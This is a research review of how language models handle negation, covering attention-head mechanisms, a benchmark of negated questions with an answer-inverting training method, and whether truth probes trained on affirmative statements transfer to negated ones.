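Earlier studies of attention heads had found suppression in other settings. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head makes the word less likely. This behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's impact. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) found that when models list several answers, such as the cities of a country, they first promote all of the answers and then suppress the ones they have already given. In both cases, though, the suppressed word is already in the text. A prompt about animals that are not amphibians doesn't contain "frog", so a head would have to attend to "amphibian" and make the names of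 amphibians less likely.

The way people use negation supports the construction hypothesis. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017), in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, observe that after "This is not a dog" we expect to hear that it is a wolf and would be surprised to hear that it is a screwdriver, although neither is a dog. They propose treating negation as a function that takes the negated word and returns probabilities for the likely alternatives. Under the construction hypothesis, a transformer does something similar.

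*How Language Models Process Negation* also cites brain research as evidence for construction, but one of the studies it cites supports suppression at least as much. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, had 78 people read phrases such as "not bad" and rate them by moving a cursor along a scale. The cursor first drifted towards "bad" and turned towards "good" from about 0.7 seconds after the adjective appeared, but it never got as far as it did for "good" itself. In a second experiment, brain recordings suggested that negation weakens the representation of an adjective without turning it into its opposite, which the researchers describe as a possible suppression mechanism.

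### Right direction, wrong answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* tests which hypothesis fits language models, using 648 pairs of prompts. The researchers wrote 81 pairs of questions by hand, had GPT-4 expand them to 162, and put each pair into four templates. Two of the resulting negated prompts are "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:". The affirmative versions replace "not" with "indeed". Each pair comes with two one-word answers, such as "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one.

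A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Call the answer to the affirmative prompt $y_+$ and the answer to the negated prompt $y_-$. For a prompt $P$, let

$$D(P) = \text{logit}_P(y_-) - \text{logit}_P(y_+),$$

so that a positive value means the model gives "dog" a higher probability than "frog". Accuracy on negated prompts is the share for which $D(P_-) > 0$. Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which $D(P_-) > D(P_+)$. It requires only that "not" shift the balance towards the right answer compared with "indeed", however small the shift and whichever answer ends up ahead.

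As in the robin example from the last section, "not" may weaken the preference for the wrong answer without reversing it. Such a pair counts towards sensitivity, but the model still gets the negated prompt wrong. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.4% on sensitivity and 50.5% on negated accuracy, so at least 46.9% of its pairs must be like this. All six models tested, which are base models with around 7 billion parameters, show much the same pattern.

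| Model | Accuracy, affirmative (%) | Accuracy, negated (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, negated, with late attention disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

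Noise alone doesn't explain the high sensitivity. When the researchers repeated the comparison 500 times with random pairs of answer words, the average shift was never as large as with the real answers. They also tried several correct answers per prompt in case "dog" was unrepresentative, and Llama's results barely changed, with 54.6% negated accuracy and 98.8% sensitivity. But a model could score very high on sensitivity merely by making words associated with "amphibian" less likely whenever "not" came before it. Since the affirmative prompts contain "indeed", part of the shift may also come from "indeed" making "frog" more likely.

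For the last column of the table, the researchers let the last token, from which the model predicts the answer, attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker with no useful content. This intervention, which they call attention sinking, cuts off information from the rest of the prompt but leaves the other parts of the network running. The change is fairly mild because Llama's last token already places 79.5% of its attention on those two positions.

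Attention sinking raised accuracy on negated prompts by 17.3 points when applied from layer 17 of Llama's 32 layers onwards. The other models gained between 7.8 and 20.7 points. Accuracy on affirmative prompts changed little. So the earlier layers move the prediction towards the right answer, but some later attention heads, which the researchers call shortcut heads, bring in the familiar association and push the prediction back towards "frog".

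The gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. About a third of the negated answers were still wrong. The shortcut heads explain part of the problem, but the layers before them don't produce a reliable answer either.

Saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its training suggest that the models were not guessing, even though their accuracy was near 50%. OLMo-2's accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training before it rose and levelled off, whereas a model that guessed would have stayed near 50%. Sensitivity was present from an early stage. The researchers think the shortcut heads may have formed during the drop.

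### From "not" to the answer

The researchers traced the correct part of the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and describe it in three stages.

In the first few layers, attention copies information about "not" to the last token of Y, for example the end of "amphibian". The researchers showed this by reducing the activations at that token, from both versions of each prompt, to two dimensions and fitting a linear classifier to tell "not" from "indeed". By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate on held-out prompts. The two sets of activations differ by a roughly constant shift, which is consistent with attention adding a "not" vector. The model must still combine this vector with Y.

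Attention in the middle layers then carries information about "not Y" to the last token of the prompt. Two experiments suggest that this happens around layer 14. In the first, the researchers patched the attention outputs at the last token, a few layers at a time, with those from the affirmative prompt, and checked whether a correct answer became wrong. In the second, they applied attention sinking to a few layers at a time. The second test is cleaner because patching brings in information from a prompt about amphibians, which might make "frog" more likely even if the patched layers had nothing to do with negation. Sinking the layers around 14 made Llama's accuracy fall sharply, sinking those around 17 made it rise, and sinking much later layers had little effect.

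This roughly agrees with the results for GPT-2 Small. Layer 14 of 32 and layers 4 to 6 of 12 are both near or somewhat before the middle of the network, and both studies intervened on the attention output at the last token. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied is well past the middle, so copy suppression probably doesn't explain the peak in GPT-2.

The researchers used the logit lens to see what the middle layers output. This technique multiplies a vector from inside the network by the matrix that normally turns the model's final activation into logits. The result shows which words the vector would make more or less likely if it went straight to the output. The attention output promoted "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

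They then had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, look for such words throughout the dataset. It received the ten most promoted words for each of layers 10 to 18 and marked any related to "not Y". It found at least one in more than 80% of the examples. When it checked the most demoted words in the same way, it found one related to Y in more than 30% of examples, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Both rates peaked at layer 14, where the interventions had the largest effect. The researchers conclude that the models use both mechanisms and rely more on construction.

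In the last stage, feed-forward blocks between roughly layers 17 and 25 turn this information into an answer. To study this stage, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Ideally, each feature has a single recognisable meaning. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one important feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For a prompt about things that are not gases at room temperature, a feature in layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver". The researchers inspected about 50 features for each of about 20 prompts and found 13 features of this kind across 8 of the prompts. For the other prompts, they either could not interpret the features or found that the autoencoder had not captured what mattered.

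### How strong is the evidence for construction?

The evidence that the middle layers matter is good, because two different interventions gave this result in two models. The claim that these layers deliver a constructed vector for "not Y" is weaker, because it depends mostly on the 80% figure.

That figure counts an example as soon as one word out of 90 is related to "not Y", because there are ten words for each of nine layers. Suppose that any given word has a 2% chance of looking related by accident. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 90 does is

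$$1 - 0.98^{90} \approx 0.84 .$$

So a fairly small error rate would be enough to produce the whole result. The paper gives no baseline, such as how often the annotator finds these words in the affirmative prompts. The annotator's instructions rule out weak or speculative links, but their worked example accepts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable" because it could relate to not decomposing. The best reason to think that part of the effect is real is that it peaks at layer 14, which accidental matches would not obviously do.

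A baseline would also help rule out simple association. As Kruszewski and colleagues explain, words with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so a head that promotes words associated with "gas" could easily promote "solid" and "liquid" even in the affirmative prompt.

Comparing 80% with 30% is risky as well. Far more words count as "not an amphibian" than as "amphibian", so an annotator has more chances to find one. Suppression also begins by promoting words that fit X, most of which are not Y anyway. If a head promotes "dog" because the prompt asks for an animal, the annotator might count that as construction, although the suppression hypothesis predicts it too. The logit lens may also be better at revealing promotion than suppression. Even for the features that promoted recognisable words, the most demoted words were mostly uninterpretable.

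The study also does not isolate the component that combines "not" with Y. "Not" is detectable at Y at layer 4, and the combined information seems to move to the last token at layer 14. The component could be a feed-forward block at Y's position, or the attention heads around layer 14 if the "not" label makes the model use a head that maps words to their opposites. *How Language Models Process Negation* mentions that Elhelo and Geva found such heads in 2025. Disabling the feed-forward blocks at Y between layers 4 and 14 would be one way to distinguish these possibilities.

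The prompts are the biggest limitation for belief probes. All four templates ask for an example of an X that is not Y, so representing alternatives to Y helps the model complete them. This is much less useful for a finished statement such as "Paris is not in France.", which the model can judge without a vector for "not in France". It could compare Paris with France first and reverse the result later, as Geiger and colleagues' retrained BERT seems to have done in some cases. If Llama processes negation at roughly the same layers in statements as in these prompts, a probe on the last token should have difficulty separating true from false negated statements before about layer 14, and any single direction for truth should appear only after that.

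## Why do models repeat an answer that the question excludes?

If a user asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", many language models answer "Madrid", although almost any other city would be correct. Jongwook Yoon and colleagues study this error in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026). The Llama and Mistral experiments in the last section used base models and four templates. Yoon and colleagues test post-trained models on a far wider range of questions and look inside the models for the cause of the failures.

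### A benchmark of questions with "not"

The benchmark has 105,048 pairs, each with an ordinary question and a negated version. The questions come from six existing datasets. Two cover facts about the world, two require reasoning about invented people and places ("Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?"), and two ask about pictures ("What is not the color of the clean shirt?"). One of the factual datasets consists of sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not".

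A program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" according to fixed rules. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna then checked the results and rejected 17%, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time.

Luna also scored the answers. If a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, Luna checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated question. If the answer had changed, Luna checked only whether the new one was of the right kind, such as a city, and not whether it was true. This omission hardly matters for capitals, but a changed answer about someone's occupation may still be wrong, because a footballer can also be a coach.

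The table shows how often each model repeated an answer that it had originally got right. The last column averages only the four datasets without pictures, because Llama and OLMo can't process images.

| Model | Correct on ordinary questions (%) | Repeated under negation, all datasets (%) | Repeated under negation, text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 54.5 |
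| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | – | 71.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | – | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 45.2 |

Yoon and colleagues report that models repeated the excluded answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest rate, and Llama, which changed its answer in only 28.9% of cases, had the highest. On text alone, the range was 44% to 71%. When models did change their answer, the new one was of the right kind 87% to 98% of the time.

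Neither commercial model was its developer's best. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the "fast and affordable" model in a series whose flagship is Sol, and Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as close to its more capable Opus 4.8. Stronger models were also public before the paper appeared. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the general release of Claude Fable 5.1, and Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's flagship. We can't tell from the benchmark results whether these stronger models also repeat excluded answers.

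A smaller worry is that Luna scores its own answers as well as those of other models. Three of the researchers checked its scoring by hand on 240 examples, and Luna matched their majority judgment on repetition 98% of the time. But all of those answers came from Gemma, so the check doesn't show whether Luna scores its own answers fairly.

### From "not" to the last token

To find out what happens inside the models, Yoon and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, and used questions on which it had successfully changed its answer. They measured its preference for the new answer over the original one:

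$$g = \log P(\text{Paris}) - \log P(\text{Madrid}).$$

Negation raises $g$. The researchers then intervened on the negated run and calculated how much of this rise the intervention undid:

$$\frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{after intervention}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{ordinary}}} .$$

A value of 0 means that the intervention did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

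They first patched the information that attention carries between particular groups of tokens. Patching what "not" sends to the category words, such as "the capital of", around layers 8 to 11 undid 15% of the rise. Patching what the category words send to the last token around layers 22 to 25 undid 22%, and the remaining words of the prompt had an equally large effect. The direct path from "not" to the last token accounted for only 1%. So "not" mostly affects the words around it first, and those words pass the effect on near the middle of the network, much as in Llama and Mistral.

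The last token could receive a specific replacement, such as "Paris", or only a sign that the question is negated. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the last token's activation in the ordinary question from its activation in the negated one. These differences make up the shared shift mentioned in the last section. At layer 22, their average cosine similarity to their mean is 0.853. (The similarity between two individual differences is lower, at roughly $0.853^2 \approx 0.73$.) The shift is therefore much the same whether the original answer is "Madrid" or "blue", so the shared part can't specify what to say instead. Yoon and colleagues call it the negation signal.

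If later layers rely on this signal, removing it should bring "Madrid" back. Subtracting the mean difference from the last token's activation restored the original answer most often at layer 25, in 48.6% of cases. At layer 24, for which the paper gives more detail, the subtraction raised the rate from 4.6% to 41.8%. But it undid only about a quarter of the rise in $g$ there, so much of the effect of "not" must lie outside this one direction.

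The result also depends on the model. The same test raised the rate from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen, and it had no effect in Llama (19.6% and 19.7%). The test did not use the best layer for Qwen or Llama. But a later experiment on factual questions used layers closer to the best ones, and the rates after removal were still only 11% for Qwen and 21% for Llama. A single shared direction seems to describe negation well in Gemma but poorly in the other two.

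The paper also doesn't compare negation with a neutral word. Inserting "really" into every question might shift the activations in a consistent direction too. But in Gemma, at least part of the shift must concern negation, since removing the shift brings back the excluded answer.

### How later layers replace the answer

Yoon and colleagues find three changes under negation in Gemma 3 12B after layer 24. Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer. Head 13 of layer 31, for example, normally gives about 36% of its attention to words like "Spain", from which it can retrieve "Madrid", but only about 9% under negation. Other heads attend more to the category words and promote capitals or colours in general. Certain neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward blocks, promote one favoured answer within the category. Like *How Language Models Process Negation*,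 this account combines suppression with a form of construction, but here the replacement doesn't depend much on what the question excludes.

The researchers tested these components by restoring them to their values from the ordinary question. Restoring five selected heads undid 21% of the rise in $g$, restoring 256 selected neurons undid 25%, and restoring both undid 35%. Restoring random heads and neurons had almost no effect.

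The evidence for what each group does is more mixed. Restoring the neurons made the original answer about 57 times more likely and the alternative about 12 times less likely, so the neurons normally suppress the original answer and promote the alternative. But when the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, the original answer became almost 4,000 times less likely and the alternative also became about three times less likely, so the neurons' strongest effect is suppression. The role of the category heads is the least certain. The evidence for it comes partly from logit-lens readings of 36 examples, and removing one of these heads made the original answer more likely, which looks more like suppression than general support for the category.

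A further experiment helps explain where the replacement answer comes from. The researchers used training to find a small set of directions that control which answer the model prefers within a category, such as one city over another. Negation tended to move activations the same way along these directions, towards the answer the model gave most often under negation, even when the original answers differed. If that answer were "Paris", the shift would help the model answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" but would make it more likely to answer "What is not the capital of France?" incorrectly.

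The benchmark results also seem to support this bias, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments on neurons and directions. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, models were less likely to change their answer when it was also their most common answer under negation. This comparison is partly circular, because repeated answers count towards which answer is most common. If most people in a dataset are footballers and a model often repeats "footballer", then "footballer" can become its most common answer under negation even if the model had no prior preference for it.

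### Why confidence makes repetition likelier

Yoon and colleagues found that, on average, the more probability a model gave to its original answer, such as Madrid, the more often it repeated that answer when the question excluded it. The strength of this pattern varied between models.

The mechanism suggests a simple explanation. Let $m$ be the lead of "Madrid" over the best alternative in the ordinary question, measured in logits, and let $s$ be the amount by which negation reduces this lead. The model changes its answer only if

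$$s > m .$$

If the model used its original answer to decide what to exclude, $s$ would grow with $m$. If "not" instead triggers a correction of roughly the same size every time, the model will fail on the questions where $m$ is largest.

When the model fails, the correction is present but too weak. Attention from head 13 of layer 31 to the answer words fell to 8.6% in successful cases but only to 17.2% in failures. The same difference appeared within 150 questions that the model got right with one form of negation and wrong with another, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

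Strengthening the correction also helped. Yoon and colleagues doubled the selected neurons' response to negation in 606 failures, which changed the answer in about 41% of them. Removing the information that five suppressing heads retrieve from the answer words changed the answer in only 5%, and both interventions together changed it in 42%. In the other three models, the combined intervention changed the answer in between a third and just under half of the failures.

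The other half of the explanation has less support. If the model repeats confident answers because it retrieves them more strongly, the heads should contribute more to the original answer when the model fails than when it succeeds. They didn't in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B they contributed clearly less. The confidence that keeps "Madrid" as the answer may come from another part of the network.

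### Training a larger correction

Yoon and colleagues turn the diagnosis into a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that negation already makes to a model's logits and enlarges it. If $z(x)$ is the vector of logits for an ordinary question and $z(x_{\text{neg}})$ the one for its negated version, the target is

$$\tilde z = z(x) + \beta\,[z(x_{\text{neg}}) - z(x)], \qquad \beta \ge 1 .$$

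The method uses the smallest $\beta$, up to a limit of 20, that puts another token ahead of the original one by at least $m$, the original token's initial lead over the runner-up. In the simplest case, the runner-up becomes the replacement, and the original token's lead over it goes from $m$ to $m - \beta s$. Setting this equal to $-m$ gives $\beta = 2m/s$. With $s = 3$, a lead of 4 requires $\beta \approx 2.7$ and a lead of 8 requires $\beta \approx 5.3$, so a more confident model gets a larger correction. Training then moves the model's output on negated questions towards the target and penalises any change on ordinary questions.

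The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from PopQA, one of the factual datasets, and compared the result with three standard methods.

| Training method | Answer changed, PopQA (%) | Right kind of answer, PopQA (%) | Answer changed, other datasets (%) | Right kind of answer, other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 | 46.9 | 96.6 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 85.0 | 97.6 |
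| Supervised fine-tuning on a replacement answer | 96.8 | 100.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 |
| Unlikelihood training (penalises the original answer) | 100.0 | 54.0 | 89.4 | 57.7 |
| Direct preference optimization (rewards a replacement over the original) | 100.0 | 42.8 | 99.2 | 52.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning looks as good as ALiT here, but the model learned to give the same answer to almost every question of a given kind. On PopQA, the most common answer to each kind of question made up about 92% of responses after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 13% after ALiT. ALiT lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

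The paper's figures for the ALiT model are inconsistent. When the paper splits the questions by whether the original answer is the model's first choice, the model changes its answer in 67% of one group and 40% of the other, which can't average to 85% or 97%. Even if the higher figures are right, a model could reach them by learning to avoid its first choice whenever a question contains a negation. The double negations that Kletz and colleagues used would reveal such a rule, but the evaluation doesn't include any.

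### Do people think of Madrid first?

Yoon and colleagues contrast this mechanism with how people read negation. They say readers first represent the un-negated content, then use it to work out what to exclude. This is the two-step theory of negation. *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* illustrates it with the sentence "The coconut is not broken", which leads a listener to imagine a broken coconut and then a whole one. In the rival one-step theory, the listener imagines the whole coconut directly.

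The introduction to the Gemma study cites three experiments for the two-step view, including the one by Fischler and colleagues on robins and trees. Another of the three, Nieuwland and Kuperberg's *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (2008), found evidence against it. They measured the N400 in 24 students. In negated sentences that were natural to say, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, just as in affirmative sentences. The readers must therefore have taken the negation into account within about 400 milliseconds. In trivial sentences such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", true and false words produced similar responses. Nieuwland and Kuperberg don't rule out that people process negation in two steps under some conditions. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge in an appendix that the steps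 need not be strictly sequential.

Later evidence is also divided. *Looks at what isn't there* tracked people's eyes as they processed negation in Croatian and English, and they never looked more at the un-negated state than at the actual one. But even the one-step theory makes an exception for negations that don't specify the actual state. *Can We Prepare to Negate?* gives the example "The dress was not red", which doesn't reveal the dress's colour. "What is not the capital of Spain?" also leaves the answer open, so both theories might predict that people think of Madrid first.

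Suppression isn't unique to language models either. *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* describes a version of the two-step theory in which people simulate the negated content and then suppress it with general-purpose inhibition. Zuanazzi and colleagues found that beta-band brain activity, which other researchers have linked to inhibition, increased when people read negated phrases. People may differ from models in that knowing the answer helps them exclude it. That is plausible for the capital of Spain, but the benchmark has no human results to compare with the models'.

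### Is it a fair question?

Hardly anyone would ask what is not the capital of Spain, so an objection like the one Gubelmann and Handschuh raised to the tests of BERT applies here too. The benchmark's checks don't address this objection, because Luna was instructed to judge grammar and ignore whether a question sounded natural.

A model that answers "Madrid" may therefore be treating "not" as a typing error. This could also explain the effect of confidence, since the more obvious the answer to the ordinary question, the more likely the user meant to ask that question. The partial suppression in failures doesn't settle whether this explanation is right, because a model could register the negation and still give the answer the user probably wanted.

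People do encounter negated questions in exams. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists wording such as "not true" among the flaws that can make questions needlessly hard. But *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* found a higher average score on negatively phrased questions (0.61) than on others (0.50), although the two groups contained different questions. The list of options in an exam question also makes the purpose of "not" clear. The prompt "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" would make its purpose clear to a language model too. If models still answered "Madrid", misplaced helpfulness would be a much less likely explanation.

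### What the negation signal means for probes

The negation signal is easy to mistake for a truth direction. If a similar signal exists at the end of statements, a probe trained only on true affirmative statements and their false negations can learn to classify these statements correctly just by detecting "not".

Models contain features that such a probe could use. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found individual sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B that largely separate negated sentences from affirmative ones across languages. Gemma's feature responds to the negation word, Llama's to other words in a negated context, and Qwen's to both. In the notation of the first section, these features encode the polarity $a$, whereas truth depends on the product $ac$.

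Testing the probe on true negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Italy", would expose the mistake, while an intervention might not. Subtracting the negation signal changes Gemma's answers, so the model uses that direction, but a direction can affect an answer without representing whether a statement is true.

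## Do truth probes trained on affirmative statements work on negated ones?

Testing a probe on negated statements can show whether training on affirmative ones taught it to detect truth or only association. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test on a type of classifier proposed for detecting a model's false statements.

### Six topics, almost no negation

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because its truth affects what comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception.

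To look for such a record, they collected 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they took true statements from tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, they changed "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote each fact and an opposite, and two people checked them. In data like this, a statement is nearly always true if its terms are associated with each other and false if they aren't.

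Their classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it is more flexible than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7B and 83% on LLaMA-2-7B. OPT itself got only 54% when they gave it a few labelled examples and asked it to judge the statements. When they trained the classifier on shuffled labels, it fitted 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so memorisation doesn't explain most of its success.

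Azaria and Mitchell also report the classifier's scores on 17 extra sentences, two of which contain a negation. It gave "Humans don't need water" a score of 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" a score of 0.08, where 0 means false. Both sentences are false, so the scores are right. A probe for association would have got them wrong, but a probe for "true and contains no negation" would also have got them right.

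### Worse than guessing

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for the 60-layer LLaMA 30B and added 10,000 statements about capitals to the training data. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negations were true.

They trained the classifier in two ways. The first used only affirmative statements from topics other than the one being tested. The second used all of the affirmative statements, including the affirmative versions of the negated test statements, plus negated statements from the other topic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

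| Test statements | Training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | affirmative only | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Facts, negated | affirmative only | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Facts, negated | with negations about companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies, affirmative | affirmative only | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | affirmative only | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
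| Companies, negated | with negations about facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

An accuracy of 50% would have been hard to interpret. The probe's output might be unrelated to whether negated statements are true, or the probe might separate true ones from false ones perfectly but have its threshold in the wrong place, and so classify them all as false.

Neither explanation accounts for an accuracy of 37%. To do this much worse than guessing, the probe must detect something that varies with the truth of the negated statements and use it in the wrong direction. Reversing all its labels for the negated facts would give 59% to 63% accuracy.

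The reversal is only partial, however. A probe that ignored "not" completely would give a statement and its negation the same verdict, so its accuracies on the two sets would satisfy

$$A_{\text{negated}} = 1 - A_{\text{affirmative}} .$$

For the scientific facts, this predicts 17% to 19%, about half of what Levinstein and Herrmann found. The prediction is approximate because they negated only some of the facts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that "not" had some effect on the probe's output.

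The results for companies are weaker evidence of a reversal. There were 550 negated statements, so random guessing would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. The score at layer 52 is below that range, the one at layer 56 is at its edge, and the one at layer 60 is slightly above it.

In the second kind of training, the 550 negations about companies made up only about 3% of the roughly 16,600 training statements, so the classifier could do well while mostly ignoring them. This may explain why that training helped so little, which surprised Levinstein and Herrmann. Including the originals may even have done harm, because a classifier that learns to label anything about the earth orbiting the sun as true will get the negation wrong. The first kind of training is the better test, and it supports Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion that the classifier had probably found a feature that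 correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

### A nearly complete reversal in RoBERTa

Singh, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, found a much cleaner reversal in masked models. They took facts from Kassner and Schütze's negated version of LAMA and created false versions using wrong answers generated by RoBERTa. This gave them all four combinations of truth and polarity, with sentences such as "Germany is a member of NATO" and "Germany is not a member of OPEC". They averaged the activations of all the tokens in each sentence and trained probes on the averages. The percentages below are for RoBERTa.

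| Probe | Training statements | Correct, affirmative | Correct, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7,000 affirmative | 82 | 23 |
| Linear | 7,000 negated | 21 | 81 |
| Linear | 7,000 of each | 68 | 66 |
| Small neural network | 7,000 of each | 85 | 85 |

A probe trained on affirmative statements is 82% accurate on affirmative statements and 23% accurate on negated ones. If "not" had no effect on the probe's output, its accuracy on negated statements would be 18%. A probe trained only on negated statements shows the reverse pattern, with high accuracy on negated statements and low accuracy on affirmative ones.

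The results in the other two rows suggest why. When an activation holds polarity and association along separate directions, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The linear probe scored below that limit even though its training data included both polarities, while the neural network scored well above it. A neural network can combine polarity and association itself, so its success doesn't show that RoBERTa had combined them. Both were available, since another linear probe could tell from the final layer whether a sentence contained "not" with 98.5% accuracy.

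Singh and colleagues got similar results for BERTNOT, a version of BERT trained not to repeat its original answer when a sentence is negated. This training changed the model's answers, but a probe trained on affirmative statements still got only 21% of negated statements right.

They conclude that these models do not take negation into account when they judge facts. Since RoBERTa also makes many mistakes when it completes negated sentences, the probes may well have been reading it correctly. However, averaging over all tokens could hide a truth value that the model stores at only one of them.

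### Simpler statements about cities

Marks and Tegmark thought that some of the earlier datasets were too confusing to settle the matter, so they built simpler ones. Their main set contains sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." It covers cities with more than 500,000 people and includes one true and one false statement for each. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a probe can't do well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. A second set adds "not" to every sentence. They also built an affirmative set and a negated set from translations of Spanish words.

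They then plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the full stop, using the two directions along which the activations varied most. True statements about cities separated from false ones in both the affirmative set and the negated set. The two sets separated in opposite directions at layer 6, roughly at right angles to each other around layers 11 and 12, and in the same direction at layer 15. A probe trained on the affirmative set should therefore do worse than chance on the negated set at layer 6, about as well as chance around layers 11 and 12, and well at layer 15.

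Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and a second feature, perhaps close association, whose correlation with truth reverses in the negated set. Both features predict truth in the affirmative set, so a probe trained only on that set uses both.

A simple model shows how this produces all three arrangements. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $c$ be $+1$ if the city and country belong together and $-1$ if they don't. Suppose that the relevant part of an activation is

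$$x = \alpha\, y\, g + \beta\, c\, h ,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are directions at right angles, each of length 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of truth and association. In affirmative statements $c = y$, so true and false separate along $\alpha g + \beta h$. In negated statements $c = -y$, so they separate along $\alpha g - \beta h$. The cosine of the angle between these two directions is

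$$\cos\theta = \frac{\alpha^2 - \beta^2}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2} .$$

If the model has computed only association, $\alpha = 0$ and the cosine is $-1$. The cosine is 0 when truth and association are equally strong, and it approaches 1 as truth becomes much stronger than association. We would expect the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw if LLaMA computes early on that Paris and France are associated and later combines this with "not".

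When $\alpha = \beta$, a probe trained on affirmative statements does no better than chance on negated ones, even though the direction $g$ would classify both sets perfectly. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that a model has no general representation of truth.

### Training on opposites

If this account is right, training on both affirmative and negated statements should help, because association predicts truth for the affirmative ones and falsehood for the negated ones. A probe then has to rely on $g$.

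Adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the average accuracy on Marks and Tegmark's other datasets. But most of the gain came on the negated Spanish translations, so the probe may simply have learned something about sentences with "not".

A second comparison avoids this problem. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and then added statements with "smaller" to the training data. The addition also raised the average accuracy on the other datasets, although they look nothing like number comparisons. On LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, the probes trained on both kinds of comparison got more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish translations right. This suggests that opposites in the training data help a probe isolate something quite general, even when the opposites don't involve negation.

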